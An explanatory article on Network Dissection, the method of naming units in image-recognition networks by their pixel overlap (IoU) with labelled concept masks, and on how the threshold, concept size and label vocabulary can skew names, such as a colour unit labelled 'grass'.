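# Naming units in vision networks by overlap scores, and how the score and the vocabulary shape the names

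## Units, labelled images and the idea of naming a unit

A neural network that processes images consists of many small components called units, each of which produces high values for some kinds of image content and low values for others. In unit naming, researchers give a unit a name such as "grass", "wheel" or "red" by comparing the places where its values are high with the places where that concept appears in a collection of labelled images. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known procedure of this kind, which is named after the paper. The resulting name depends on the unit, the score that measures the match and the list of available concepts. Either the score or the list can produce a misleading name. For example, a unit that responds to green may be named "grass".

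### What a unit computes

A convolutional network takes in an image as a grid of pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer turns one stack of grids into another. It does this with filters, which are small blocks of weights that the network acquires in training. The network places a filter over a small window of the input, multiplies each input value by the weight lying over it, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. Then it moves the filter along and repeats the sum with the same weights. For filter $k$ the value at row $i$ and column $j$ is

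$$A_k(i,j) = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_{c,u,v} w_{k,c,u,v}\; x_c(i+u,\, j+v)\Big)$$

where $x_c$ is the $c$-th input grid, $u$ and $v$ run over the positions in the window, $w$ holds the weights and $b_k$ is the constant. (The formula moves the filter one position at a time; some layers take larger steps.)

The whole grid $A_k$ is the activation map of filter $k$ for that image. It has one value per location, which is high where the image content fits the filter's weights. A unit is one such filter together with its map, or one channel of a convolutional layer. In layers that have no grid, a unit is a single neuron. In either case, a researcher studies the unit's response to images separately from the other units in the layer.

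A unit in the first layer depends on a small patch of the image and a unit in the last layer on a large one. In AlexNet, a 2012 network that much of this research uses, each value in the first convolutional layer depends on a square of 11 by 11 pixels, and the squares for neighbouring values are 4 pixels apart. Each later step with a window $n$ positions wide adds $n-1$ times the current spacing to the width of the square. The first such step is pooling, which keeps the largest value in each 3-by-3 block of the map, so the square becomes 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels wide. Pooling also keeps only every second position, which doubles the spacing to 8 pixels. The second convolutional layer has 5-by-5 windows and adds 4 × 8 pixels, and the pooling after it adds 2 × 8, which brings the width to 67 pixels. After the last pooling step, the square is 195 pixels wide, in an image 227 pixels wide.

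These figures are upper limits, since a unit may have weights near zero over much of its square. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) measured the area that actually affects a unit's activation. They took the images that activated a unit most strongly and made about 5,000 copies of each, with a random patch of 11 by 11 pixels covering a different spot in each copy. A large change in activation meant that the unit depended on the covered spot. They centred the results on the location of the strongest activation and averaged them over the images. They report the following sizes for an AlexNet trained to classify scenes, where "conv" marks a convolutional layer and "pool" the pooling step after one.

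| Layer | Units | Size of activation map | Side of square, from the architecture (pixels) | Side of square, as measured (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 96 | 27 × 27 | 19 | 17.8 |
| pool2 | 256 | 13 × 13 | 67 | 37.4 |
| conv3 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 99 | 52.1 |
| conv4 | 384 | 13 × 13 | 131 | 60.0 |
| pool5 | 256 | 6 × 6 | 195 | 72.0 |

A square 18 pixels wide has room for an edge or a patch of colour, while one 72 pixels wide can hold a lamp or a head, so names for objects only start to make sense in the later layers.

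### Names from human raters

Zhou and colleagues wanted to name units to find out whether a network trained to recognise scenes also learns to detect objects. They compared two copies of AlexNet, one trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 object categories, and the other on Places, with 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories such as bedroom or art gallery. The Places network had no object labels to learn from, but a bedroom is largely made up of objects such as beds, side tables and lamps, so the network might have developed units for them anyway. To check, the researchers had to work out what each unit responded to.

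The researchers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each unit, a worker looked at the 60 images that activated it most strongly, each showing only the active region. The worker described the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six groups: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes. To check quality, the researchers mixed in three images with strongly negative scores for the unit, and a worker had to reject all three before submitting. The unit's precision was the percentage of images that fitted the theme.

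Around 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%. Among these, units for simple elements and colours were common in the early layers, and units for objects and scenes in the later ones. In the last layer of the Places network, the workers' object names included buildings (15 units), people (9) and lamps (6). Each lamp unit responded to a particular type of lamp. The workers gave no object name to 115 of the layer's 256 units.

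With an inventory like this, researchers can ask why a network has the units it has. Zhou and colleagues counted the units for each object and found that the counts had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object occurs in scene photographs, and 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which the object is the most informative clue. So the network's units seem to depend more on how useful an object is for telling scenes apart than on how common it is, a pattern that would be hard to see without named units to count.

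The advantage of free wording is that a worker can write "horizontal lines" even if nobody put that phrase on a list beforehand. But it makes the names awkward to count, and the researchers had to map the workers' phrases onto a fixed set of object categories by hand before computing those correlations. The 60 images also come from the very top of the ranking, so they don't show what the unit does at more moderate levels of activation.

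The larger obstacle was the amount of human work. Sixty images for each of 256 units makes 15,360 images to inspect for one layer of AlexNet. The last convolutional block of ResNet-152, a later and much deeper network, has 2,048 output channels, which would require 122,880 images even with one worker per unit. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) argued for automating the work partly because human evaluation does not scale to networks of ResNet's size. Comparing networks adds still more work. Bau and colleagues examined two dozen networks, with different architectures and training tasks, and each would have needed its own round of raters.

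### Replacing the rater with labelled images

In Network Dissection, people label a collection of images once, before any unit is examined, and a program then compares every unit of any network with those labels. A concept mask is the set of pixels in an image that carry a concept's label. The program treats each unit as a detector of those pixels and names it after the concept whose masks it matches best. The match is measured by intersection over union, the number of pixels that two masks share divided by the number in at least one of them. According to the documentation of the code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released, dissecting the last convolutional layer of AlexNet takes about 40 minutes.

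The motive for naming units had not changed since 2014. On the project page for *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues describe units with recognisable names as only a hint that deep networks may not be entirely opaque. The automatic names reproduce the earlier finding about objects. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied an updated version of the method to VGG-16, another widely used network, after training it on 365 scene categories. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 51 classes of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Unit 150 matched airplanes, although the training task had no object labels.

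### Broden

The 2017 work used a labelled collection called Broden, short for "broadly and densely labeled dataset". Bau and colleagues assembled it from five existing collections. Scenes, objects and parts come from ADE, with more objects and parts from Pascal-Context and Pascal-Part. Materials come from OpenSurfaces, and textures, with names such as "striped" or "polka-dotted", come from the Describable Textures Dataset.

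The five sources use different words for the same things, so the researchers merged labels that share a synonym and ignored distinctions of position such as "left" and "top". They excluded 29 synonyms that were too general to merge on, such as "machine" for "car". They kept only concepts that appear in at least 10 images. This left Broden with 1,197 concepts, which form the vocabulary from which a unit's name may come. Bau and colleagues break the collection down as follows.

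| Category | Classes | Average images per class | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 584 | 491 | Pascal-Context and ADE |
| Scene | 468 | 38 | ADE |
| Part | 234 | 854 | Pascal-Part and ADE |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | Describable Textures Dataset |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | OpenSurfaces |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | Generated automatically |

The classes in the table add up to 1,376, which is 179 more than the stated total, probably because some were counted more than once. The code that Bau and colleagues released allows a label to belong to several categories. For example, "door" might be both an object in a room and a part of a car. The code then assigns the label to the category in which it covers the most area.

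For most categories, people labelled the images pixel by pixel, so the concept mask follows the outline of the thing labelled. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images instead, so the mask for "kitchen" or "striped" covers every pixel of the photograph, including any that show nothing striped. The number of images per concept also varies greatly between categories, with scene classes averaging 38 and materials averaging 1,703.

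Colours are the only labels in the table that no person marked in these images. A program gives every pixel one of eleven names: black, blue, brown, grey, green, orange, pink, purple, red, white or yellow. It uses the method from *Learning Color Names for Real-World Applications* (van de Weijer, Schmid and colleagues, 2009). Earlier researchers had asked people to name colour chips under controlled light, but van de Weijer and colleagues doubted that those names would work for ordinary photographs. They instead collected 250 images per colour from Google's image search, with queries such as "red+color", and fitted a statistical model that treats each image as a mixture of colour names. Almost 20% of the images did not contain the colour in the query, so the model had to be fitted despite these wrong labels.

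Inria's web page about this work, *Color Naming*, illustrates the gain with a photograph of a yellow car. Parts of the car are labelled orange and brown when the colour names are learned from colour chips, but all of it is labelled yellow when they are learned from photographs.

Bau and colleagues label colours with a lookup table. They reduce each of a pixel's three colour values to 32 levels and look up the most probable name for that combination. The label depends on nothing else in the image, so a white wall in deep shadow can be labelled grey even though a person in the room would call it white. The reported figure of 59,250 images per colour includes every image in which the colour occurs, however small the area, and most photographs contain at least a few pixels of most colours.

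### Several true labels on one pixel

Labels in Broden overlap by design. Bau and colleagues give the example of a black pixel that one source labels "left front cat leg". After merging, the pixel has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". All three are correct, but their masks differ greatly in extent. The "cat" mask covers the whole animal, the "leg" mask covers only its legs, and the "black" mask covers everything black in the picture, which might include a shadow or a television screen.

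Colour labels normally overlap with other labels. Colours make up fewer than 1% of the concepts in the vocabulary, but every pixel of every image has a colour label. A pixel with an object label therefore also has a colour label, and often a part or material label too.

The resulting names are correspondingly mixed. In MIT's *101/384 units covering 38 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, a list of results for the third convolutional layer of one network, unit 232 is named "skyscraper" (an object), unit 143 "wheel" (a part), unit 178 "banded" (a texture) and unit 383 "purple" (a colour). These are weak matches, each with a score of 0.03. The list presents all four kinds of name side by side, although they are not mutually exclusive, since a skyscraper may well be banded.

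If a unit is active on the legs of black cats, the program compares it with the masks for "cat", "leg" and "black". The output file records the best match within each category, so all three labels could appear in the unit's row, but only one becomes the unit's name. Each label is true of those pixels, so the program must choose the name on some other basis.

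## How Network Dissection scores a unit, step by step

Network Dissection names a unit after the concept with the highest intersection over union (IoU). This treats the unit as a segmentation model, which marks the pixels that belong to a given thing, although nobody trained the unit to do this. The procedure doesn't change the network and only requires running the images through it once.

### From activation map to unit mask

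The program first runs every Broden image through the network and records the activation map $A_k(x)$ of each unit $k$ for each image $x$. It then pools all the values that a unit produced, at every location in every image, and finds the threshold $T_k$ that 0.5% of them exceed:

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

Here $a_k$ is a single value picked at random from the pool. Broden has 63,305 images, according to course slides from the University of Cambridge, so a unit with 13-by-13 maps produces about 10.7 million values. About 53,500 of these lie above the threshold, which is less than one location per image on average. A unit may be active over a large area in some images and nowhere in most of the others.

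Each unit needs its own threshold because units activate on different scales. One might peak at 5 and another at 200. Multiplying all of a unit's values by ten would also multiply its threshold by ten, so the same locations would exceed it. The drawback is that every unit gets a mask of roughly the same total size, whether or not it responds to anything recognisable.

The map is much coarser than the image, so the program enlarges it by bilinear interpolation, which fills each gap with a weighted average of the four surrounding values. The program places each original value at the centre of the square of pixels on which that value depends. Suppose two neighbouring values are 2 and 6 and the threshold is 5. The interpolated values rise evenly between them, so the edge of the active region lies three quarters of the way from the 2 to the 6. The enlarged map is $S_k(x)$, and the unit mask $M_k(x)$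 consists of all pixels where $S_k(x) \geq T_k$.

A shorter paper on the method, *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, describes the threshold as selecting 0.5% of the pixels. That figure is only approximate if the threshold comes from the original map and the mask from the enlarged one, as in the full paper. The interpolation method also slightly affects the scores. According to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, NetDissect-Lite, a later and faster version of the code, gives slightly different results because it enlarges the maps with a faster function.

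### From two masks to a score

The program now compares each unit mask with each concept mask. The score of unit $k$ for concept $c$ is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_{x \in D_c} |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_{x \in D_c} |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

where $L_c(x)$ is the concept mask of $c$ in image $x$, the bars count pixels, $\cap$ selects the pixels in both masks and $\cup$ the pixels in at least one. $D_c$ is the set of images with at least one label from the same category as $c$, such as "object" or "texture". The score is 0 if the masks never overlap and 1 if they coincide in every image.

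The code that Bau and colleagues released first stores pixel counts for each image, including how many pixels each unit shares with each label. It then computes this fraction from the stored counts in a separate step, rather than image by image. A researcher can therefore calculate a different score from the same counts without running the network again.

As an example, take four photographs of 100 pixels each, all with object labels, and a unit that responds to large lawns.

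| Image | Pixels in "grass" mask | Pixels in unit mask | Pixels in both | Pixels in either | IoU for this image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, a lawn | 60 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0.50 |
| 2, a street with a tuft of grass | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3, a house with a strip of grass | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4, a green car | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Sum | 65 | 35 | 30 | 70 | |

The dataset-wide IoU is 30/70, or 0.43, while the average of the four per-image scores is only 0.125. Suppose a second unit is active on all the grass pixels in images 2 and 3 and nowhere else. Its dataset-wide IoU is 5/65, or 0.08. Its scores on the first three images are 0, 1 and 1, and it has no score for image 4 because both masks are empty there, so its average is 0.67. The first unit is the better match for "grass" by dataset-wide IoU, but the second is better by the per-image average.

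The two measures differ because the dataset-wide IoU is an average of the per-image scores, weighted by the number of pixels in either mask. Images with large areas of a concept therefore count most, and a unit that responds to distant cars but not to close-ups will score poorly for "car". The advantage of this weighting is that small mistakes have small effects. In image 4, the unit is active on five pixels without grass, which adds only five pixels to the union. In a plain average, a single stray pixel would give the image a score of zero, the same as if the unit had been active on the whole image.

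### Which images count

Bau and colleagues restrict the sums to $D_c$ because Broden's five sources have different kinds of labels. The texture photographs, for instance, have no object labels. If a unit for grass is active on a texture photograph that happens to show grass, there is no "grass" mask to compare it with, so without the restriction the active pixels would count as errors.

The restriction means that scores from different categories come from different sets of images. Colour labels cover every image in Broden, while texture labels cover at most about 6,600, based on 47 textures with an average of 140 images each. A unit's score for "striped" therefore excludes its activity on the other 90% of the collection. The unit mask fills 0.5% of the pixels across the whole collection, but it may fill far more or far less of the texture photographs.

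Adding a fifth image to the example, a close-up of a basket, shows the effect on the name. Its only labels are the texture "woven", which covers all 100 pixels, and colours other than green. The lawn unit is active on 40 of its pixels. Suppose the first four images contain 70, 10, 12 and 8 green pixels, and that these include every pixel where the unit is active in those images.

| Concept | Score with the restriction | Score if all five images counted |
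|---|---|---|
| grass (object) | 30/70 = 0.43 | 30/110 = 0.27 |
| woven (texture) | 40/100 = 0.40 | 40/135 = 0.30 |
| green (colour) | 35/140 = 0.25 | 35/140 = 0.25 |

With the restriction the unit is named "grass", and without it "woven". The score for "green" is the same in both columns because the colour category already includes all five images. A colour is therefore the only kind of concept for which every active pixel in the collection counts, while an object or a texture is compared with the unit on a selection of images. (The area a concept covers also affects its score, independently of this rule.)

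### Detectors and unique detectors

Every unit that shares at least one pixel with some concept has a best match, even if the match is poor. Bau and colleagues therefore call a unit a detector only if its IoU exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, since two masks of equal area reach it when they share about 8% of their pixels, so a detector may miss most instances of its concept. A unit can pass the threshold for several concepts, but the paper's analysis keeps only the highest-scoring one.

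Network Dissection summarises a layer by counting the different concepts its detectors are named after, and calls this the number of unique detectors. MIT CSAIL, where the method was developed, published results for a layer with 256 units, of which 99 are detectors for 61 concepts. Of the detectors, 51 are named after objects, 36 after textures, 5 after scenes, 4 after parts, 2 after materials and 1 after a colour. Six units are named "tree" and together add only one to the count. "Skyscraper" adds two because Broden includes it as both an object and a scene.

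The two counts can give quite different impressions of a layer. Another list from MIT CSAIL, again for 256 units, has 88 detectors but only 29 concepts. At least 19 of those detectors are named "grass" or "sky". The two layers have similar numbers of detectors, but the first has more than twice as many unique detectors.

The sample script for plotting these numbers in the released code counts units slightly differently. It applies the cut-off within each category, so a unit that scores 0.06 for "grass" and 0.05 for "green" counts as both an object detector and a colour detector. Before comparing published counts, it helps to check which rule produced them.

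Bau and colleagues describe IoU as an objective score that is "comparable across networks". The argument is that the images, concept masks and 0.5% threshold are the same for every network, and that the threshold removes differences in the scale of activations. On this basis, they rank ResNet first among the architectures they tested, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They also find more unique detectors in networks trained on scenes than in those trained on ImageNet's object categories.

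The comparison is fairest when the layers have the same number of units. In one experiment, Bau and colleagues used a rotation to replace the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%. The rotation preserved the layer's width and all its information, so the names seem to depend on the particular units that training produced.

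Comparisons between architectures are harder to interpret, because a layer with 2,048 units has more chances to match a new concept than a layer with 256. When Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 units, it produced many more unique detectors, though they also removed the fully connected layers that normally follow it, so width was not the only change. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of unique detectors. Width might therefore explain some of ResNet's lead over AlexNet, but probably not all of it.

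Network Dissection also states that the choice of 0.04 does not affect its qualitative results, because a different cut-off changes the number of detectors in every network but leaves the ranking of the networks stable. In the first of the two lists, going by the rounded scores, a cut-off of 0.10 would leave 17 detectors for 15 concepts, while a cut-off of 0.03 would give about 170. A statement such as "39% of the units are detectors" therefore means little without the cut-off.

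### Predicted masks in the 2020 version

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* changed both masks. The unit mask now contains the top 1% of activations instead of the top 0.5%. The concept masks no longer come from people who labelled the images. A segmentation network, trained on labelled scenes from ADE, predicts them for objects, parts and materials, while colour names still come from a lookup table. The score becomes

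$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{P\big[s_c(x,p) \wedge a_u(x,p) > t_u\big]}{P\big[s_c(x,p) \vee a_u(x,p) > t_u\big]}$$

where $a_u(x,p)$ is the enlarged activation of unit $u$ at pixel $p$ of image $x$, $t_u$ is the 1% threshold, and $s_c(x,p)$ is true if the pixel belongs to the predicted mask of concept $c$. The symbols $\wedge$ and $\vee$ mean "and" and "or". The probabilities refer to a pixel chosen at random from all the images, so this is the earlier fraction with both sums divided by the total number of pixels. The cut-off remains 4%.

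The segmentation network can predict masks for any photograph, so the researchers could test the scene classifier on held-out images of the kind it was trained to classify. They also no longer needed to restrict the sums by category. But the segmentation network makes mistakes. Its mean IoU against human labels, averaged over classes, is 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials.

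A mistake can move a unit's score in either direction, depending on whether the unit is active at the pixel in question.

| Mistake at a pixel | Unit active there | Unit not active there |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted mask omits a pixel of the concept | Score falls, because the intersection loses a pixel | Score rises, because the union loses a pixel |
| The predicted mask includes a pixel without the concept | Score rises, because the intersection gains a pixel | Score falls, because the union gains a pixel |

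A unit that is active on exactly the true pixels of an object would have a score equal to the overlap between the true mask and the predicted mask, which is the segmentation network's own IoU for that class. If the network does as well on the new photographs as in its own evaluation, this score would be about 0.23 for an average object and 0.54 for an average material. Colour scores have no comparable loss, because the lookup table defines the colour labels. Prediction errors therefore affect the categories unequally, but the unit is still named after the concept with the highest score.

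Errors that the two networks share are harder to notice. If the segmentation network labels a blue wall as sky, and a unit is active on both blue walls and sky, the unit's score for "sky" goes up, and nothing in the score distinguishes the false match from a true one.

A unit with a low score can still be useful. Unit 150 of the scene classifier, named "airplane", has an IoU of only 9.0%. Yet on ImageNet, where people had labelled whole images, its peak activation separated two airplane classes from all the other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. IoU measures only how well the unit marks an airplane's outline, which is harder than detecting whether an image contains one.

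Faulty masks had already been a problem two years earlier, when Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) applied the method to networks that generate images, in *GAN Dissection*. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, turns random numbers into a new picture that nobody has labelled, so the researchers had to rely on a segmentation network for the masks. That network performed poorly on distorted pictures. In one GAN that generated bedrooms, some units received the labels "sky", "ground" and "building". These labels disappeared when the researchers excluded the units whose most strongly activating images scored worst on a statistical measure of realism.

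### A separate threshold for each concept

*GAN Dissection* also replaced the fixed threshold. Instead of giving each unit one mask and comparing it with every concept, the program chooses a new threshold $t_{u,c}$ for each pair of unit $u$ and concept $c$:

$$t_{u,c} = \arg\max_t \frac{I(M_t;\, L_c)}{H(M_t,\, L_c)}$$

Here $M_t$ is the unit mask at threshold $t$ and $L_c$ is the predicted concept mask. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing whether a pixel is in one mask reduces the uncertainty about whether it is in the other. The joint entropy $H$ is the total uncertainty about both. The ratio $I/H$ is 0 if the masks are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. The program then computes the IoU at the chosen threshold.

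Suppose a concept covers 30% of all pixels. At a high threshold, the unit mask covers 1% of all pixels, all of them on the concept. The ratio is 0.02 and the IoU is 1/30, or 0.03. The unit would fail the 0.04 cut-off even though it makes no false matches. At a lower threshold, the mask covers 25% of all pixels, and its overlap with the concept covers 22%. The ratio rises to 0.29 and the IoU to 22/33, or 0.67. The procedure would pick the lower threshold, and the unit would count as a strong match for the concept.

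This scores large concepts more fairly, but it also means fitting an extra number, the threshold, for each pair of unit and concept, which can make an accidental match look better than it is. Bau and colleagues guard against this by choosing the threshold on a separate set of images. They also use a slightly higher cut-off of 0.05. Their examples include a unit in a dining-room generator that matches tables with an IoU of 0.34 and one in a living-room generator that matches sofas with an IoU of 0.29.

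Using a separate threshold for each concept also slightly changes what a name means. With a fixed threshold, every name for a unit describes the same top 0.5% or 1% of its activations. With separate thresholds, "table" might describe the unit at moderate activation and "lamp" the same unit near its peak, so the two scores are based on different unit masks. The 2020 paper returned to the fixed 1% threshold for both the image generator and the classifier.

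## Why overlap scores can name a colour unit after an object

With a fixed threshold, every unit mask covers about the same area, which is 0.5% of all pixels in the 2017 version of Network Dissection. The concepts in Broden vary much more in size, from small object parts to colours that cover a large share of the collection. Two masks can only reach a high IoU if their areas are similar, so a concept's score depends partly on how close its area is to that of the unit mask. Common colours are far larger than the unit mask, so a unit that is active only on green pixels can score higher for "grass" than for "green".

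### The size ceiling

Let $m$ be the share of all pixels that lie in the unit mask, and $s$ the share that lie in the concept mask. The masks cannot have more pixels in common than the smaller one contains, and together they cover at least as many pixels as the larger one. Therefore

$$\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{\min(m, s)}{\max(m, s)}$$

This limit is the size ceiling. A unit reaches it only when one of the two masks lies entirely inside the other.

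Every pixel in Broden has exactly one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers 1/11 of all pixels, or 9.1%. With a unit mask of 0.5%, the highest possible score for a colour of that size is 0.5/9.1, or 0.055. If a colour covers more than 12.5% of the pixels, its highest possible score is below 0.04, so even a unit that is active only on that colour doesn't count as a detector. At most seven of the eleven colours can be this common, because the shares add up to 100%. The 2020 version uses a unit mask of 1%, which raises the limit to 25%, and at most three colours can exceed that.

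The ceiling also determines how strict the 0.04 cut-off is. For a unit mask of 0.5%, the requirements are as follows.

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Size ceiling | Share of the unit mask that must lie on the concept to reach 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.04 | 4% (the whole concept) |
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 5% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 19% |
| 8% | 0.0625 | 65% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% |

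*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the 0.04 cut-off as surprisingly low and unexplained. It is low for a concept about as large as the unit mask, but very hard for a common colour to reach. Raising it to 0.10 would address the criticism for mid-sized concepts, but then no colour covering more than 5% of the pixels could match any unit.

These figures are approximate, because enlarging the activation map can change the size of the unit mask, and because $m$ and $s$ for objects and textures are measured only over images that carry such labels. This restriction raises the ceiling for textures. Each of the 47 textures covers whole photographs, so if every texture photograph has one texture label, the average texture fills 2.1% of the images used to score it. Its ceiling is then about 0.23 for a unit that fills 0.5% of those images, and higher for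 one that fills 1% or 2%.

### A green unit named "grass"

In an invented example, a collection has 100,000 pixels, of which 8,000 are green and 2,000 are grass. A unit is active on 500 pixels, all of them green, and 200 of these are grass.

| Concept | Pixels in concept mask | Pixels in both masks | Pixels in either mask | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | 8,000 | 500 | 8,000 | 0.0625 |
| grass | 2,000 | 200 | 2,300 | 0.087 |

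Network Dissection would name this unit "grass", even though all of its mask is green and only 40% of it covers grass. The score for "green" is as high as it can be for a mask of this size.

To find the general condition, let $a$ be the share of the unit mask that lies on grass and $g$ the share of all pixels that are grass. The unit mask lies entirely inside the green area, so the IoU for "green" is $m/s$. "Grass" scores higher when

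$$\frac{am}{m + g - am} > \frac{m}{s} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad a > \frac{m+g}{m+s}$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 2.5/8.5, or about 29%. The unit therefore gets the name "grass" once about 29% of its mask lies on grass, even if the other 71% lies on green cars, bottles and curtains.

A real colour unit would also be active on some pixels of other colours. If only a share $c$ of the mask is green, the condition becomes

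$$\frac{a}{c} > \frac{m+g}{m+s}$$

If 80% of the mask lies on green, for instance, "grass" needs only about 24%. More generally, for a given unit mask, IoU ranks concepts by the share of the mask that lies on each one, divided by the sum of the concept's size and the mask's size. A concept four times as large as another therefore needs nearly four times the overlap to score as high, as long as both are much larger than the mask.

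Size alone is not enough to produce the wrong name, however. If the unit were active on a random sample of the green pixels, it would cover 500 of 8,000, or 6.25%, and on average no more than 6.25% of the grass. The IoU for "grass" can never exceed the fraction of the grass that the unit covers, so "green" would score higher. To be named "grass", the unit must cover somewhat more grass than a random sample of the same number of green pixels would. If all the grass in the example is green, an average of 25% of a random sample would fall on grass, and the name changes to "grass" when 29% of the unit's mask does.

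The mask contains only the strongest sixteenth of the unit's possible green pixels, so small differences in activation determine which pixels it includes and could be enough to close that gap. A sunlit lawn is large, bright and evenly green, and a colour unit might well reach its highest values there slightly more often than on a dark green door. The mask would then contain a large share of grass, and the unit would be named after an object because of its overlap score.

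The 40% in the example is higher than the averages measured in real networks. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) measures how much of each unit mask lies on the concept that Network Dissection chose for it, using 50 randomly chosen units per network. The average was 15% for AlexNet, 10% for a ResNet trained on ImageNet and 7% for DenseNet-161. These averages include units whose IoU falls below 0.04, so the figures for detectors alone are probably higher. Still, for a typical unit in these samples, most of the active pixels lie outside the concept in its name.

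### Rare colours and small objects

The same problem arises whenever a large concept overlaps with a smaller one, because the derivation doesn't require one of them to be a colour. The problem disappears when the colour is rare.

Suppose purple covers 1% of all pixels, flowers cover 2%, and a unit is active on half of the purple pixels and nowhere else. Its IoU for "purple" is 0.5. "Flower" would score higher only if $a > 2.5/1.5$, which is impossible because $a$, the share of the unit's mask that lies on flowers, cannot exceed 1. In this case the error can go the other way, and a unit that mostly marks flowers can be named after a colour. If 80% of a mask of the same size lies on flowers and 50% of it is purple, the unit scores 0.19 for "flower" and 0.20 for "purple".

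Very small concepts have the same difficulty as very large ones. A concept that covers less than 0.02% of the pixels cannot score as high as 0.04. In images 227 pixels wide, 0.02% is about ten pixels per image on average. An object that covers 500 pixels in one image out of fifty would be at the limit, so a unit could pass only if its mask covered the object completely, with the rest of the mask falling elsewhere.

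Mask errors also lower the score more for small objects than for large ones, and coarse activation maps make this worse, according to *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (2021), which uses dataset-wide IoU to score predicted masks of body parts. Zhou, Bau and colleagues mention in their longer paper on Network Dissection that enlarged maps may be misaligned by a few pixels. If a square mask shifts sideways by 4 pixels, its IoU with the original falls to 0.92 when the square is 100 pixels wide, but to 0.60 when it is 16 pixels wide.

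That longer paper lists five potential biases of the method: the misalignment, concepts missing from Broden, units that respond to something more specific than any label, concepts that a group of units represents jointly, and the advantage large networks have in the count of unique detectors. It does not list concept size, although the size ceiling follows directly from its definition of the score.

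### Broad masks favour large concepts

If common colours score poorly because they cover a much larger area than the unit's mask, a larger mask should raise their scores. Suppose the researchers lower the threshold in the grass example, so that the mask grows but remains entirely green, with 40% of it still on grass.

| Share of pixels in the unit mask | IoU for "green" | IoU for "grass" | Share of the mask that "grass" needs for the higher score |
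|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.0625 | 0.087 | 29% |
| 1% | 0.125 | 0.154 | 33% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 40% |
| 4% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 50% |

At 2% the scores are equal, and beyond that the unit gets the name "green", even though only the number of pixels has changed and their mix is the same. If the threshold were so low that every pixel counted as active, each concept's IoU would equal the share of pixels it covers, and every unit would be named after the largest concept.

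Zhou and colleagues observed a shift of this kind in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places. They varied the share of activations above the threshold from 0.25% to 4%. With higher shares, more units received names for colours, textures and other general concepts, while shares below 0.5% led to fewer object names. They also plotted the scores of two units. One best matches paintings and the other horses at the usual threshold, but "brown" is the best match for both at a loose threshold.

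Zhou and colleagues take this as an argument for the strict threshold, since it brings out what is specific to each unit. They interpret both units as responding to brown in general and most strongly to paintings or horses. The table suggests another possible cause. If brown covered 15% of the pixels, its highest possible score would be 0.03 with a mask covering 0.5% of them and 0.27 with a mask covering 4%. Lowering the threshold could then raise the score for "brown" above the score for "horse", even if the same share of pixels were brown at every level of the unit's activity. The plots cannot separate the two explanations, because lowering the threshold changes both which pixels are in the mask and how many.

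La Rosa and colleagues found the same general pattern, with colour names gaining from wide ranges of activation and object names from narrow ones. They considered mask size as the cause but rejected it because colours and objects cover similar areas. Whether this rules out mask size depends on how they averaged the areas. A colour might cover as much of a photograph as an object does when both are present, but the average colour in Broden appears in about 120 times as many images as the average object, and dataset-wide IoU adds up the pixels over all of them. If each pixel had one object label, the average object would cover 1/584 of the pixels, or 0.17%, compared with 9.1% for the average colour. Large objects such as sky cover more than the average object, so the argument against mask size is stronger for them.

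Other evidence indicates that a unit's name depends on more than mask size. La Rosa (2024), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, reports the categories of names for 100 randomly chosen units, once for ranges that start from the highest activations and once for ranges that start from the lowest. The 2023 paper notes that the results differ between the two directions at the same threshold. A mask of a given size thus seems to get different names depending on which activations it contains.

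### The published lists for AlexNet

Whether the ceiling matters in practice depends on how common each colour is. Bau and colleagues report the average number of images that contain each colour, but not how many pixels each colour covers. The scores of individual units give some indirect evidence. MIT CSAIL published the names and scores of all 96 units in the first layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, and similar lists for later layers and other training sets. The table gives the highest score among the units with each name. A dash means no unit in the layer has that name.

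| Layer and training images | red | yellow | blue | purple | green | white | black | grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1, ImageNet | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 | – | 0.03 | 0.02 | – |
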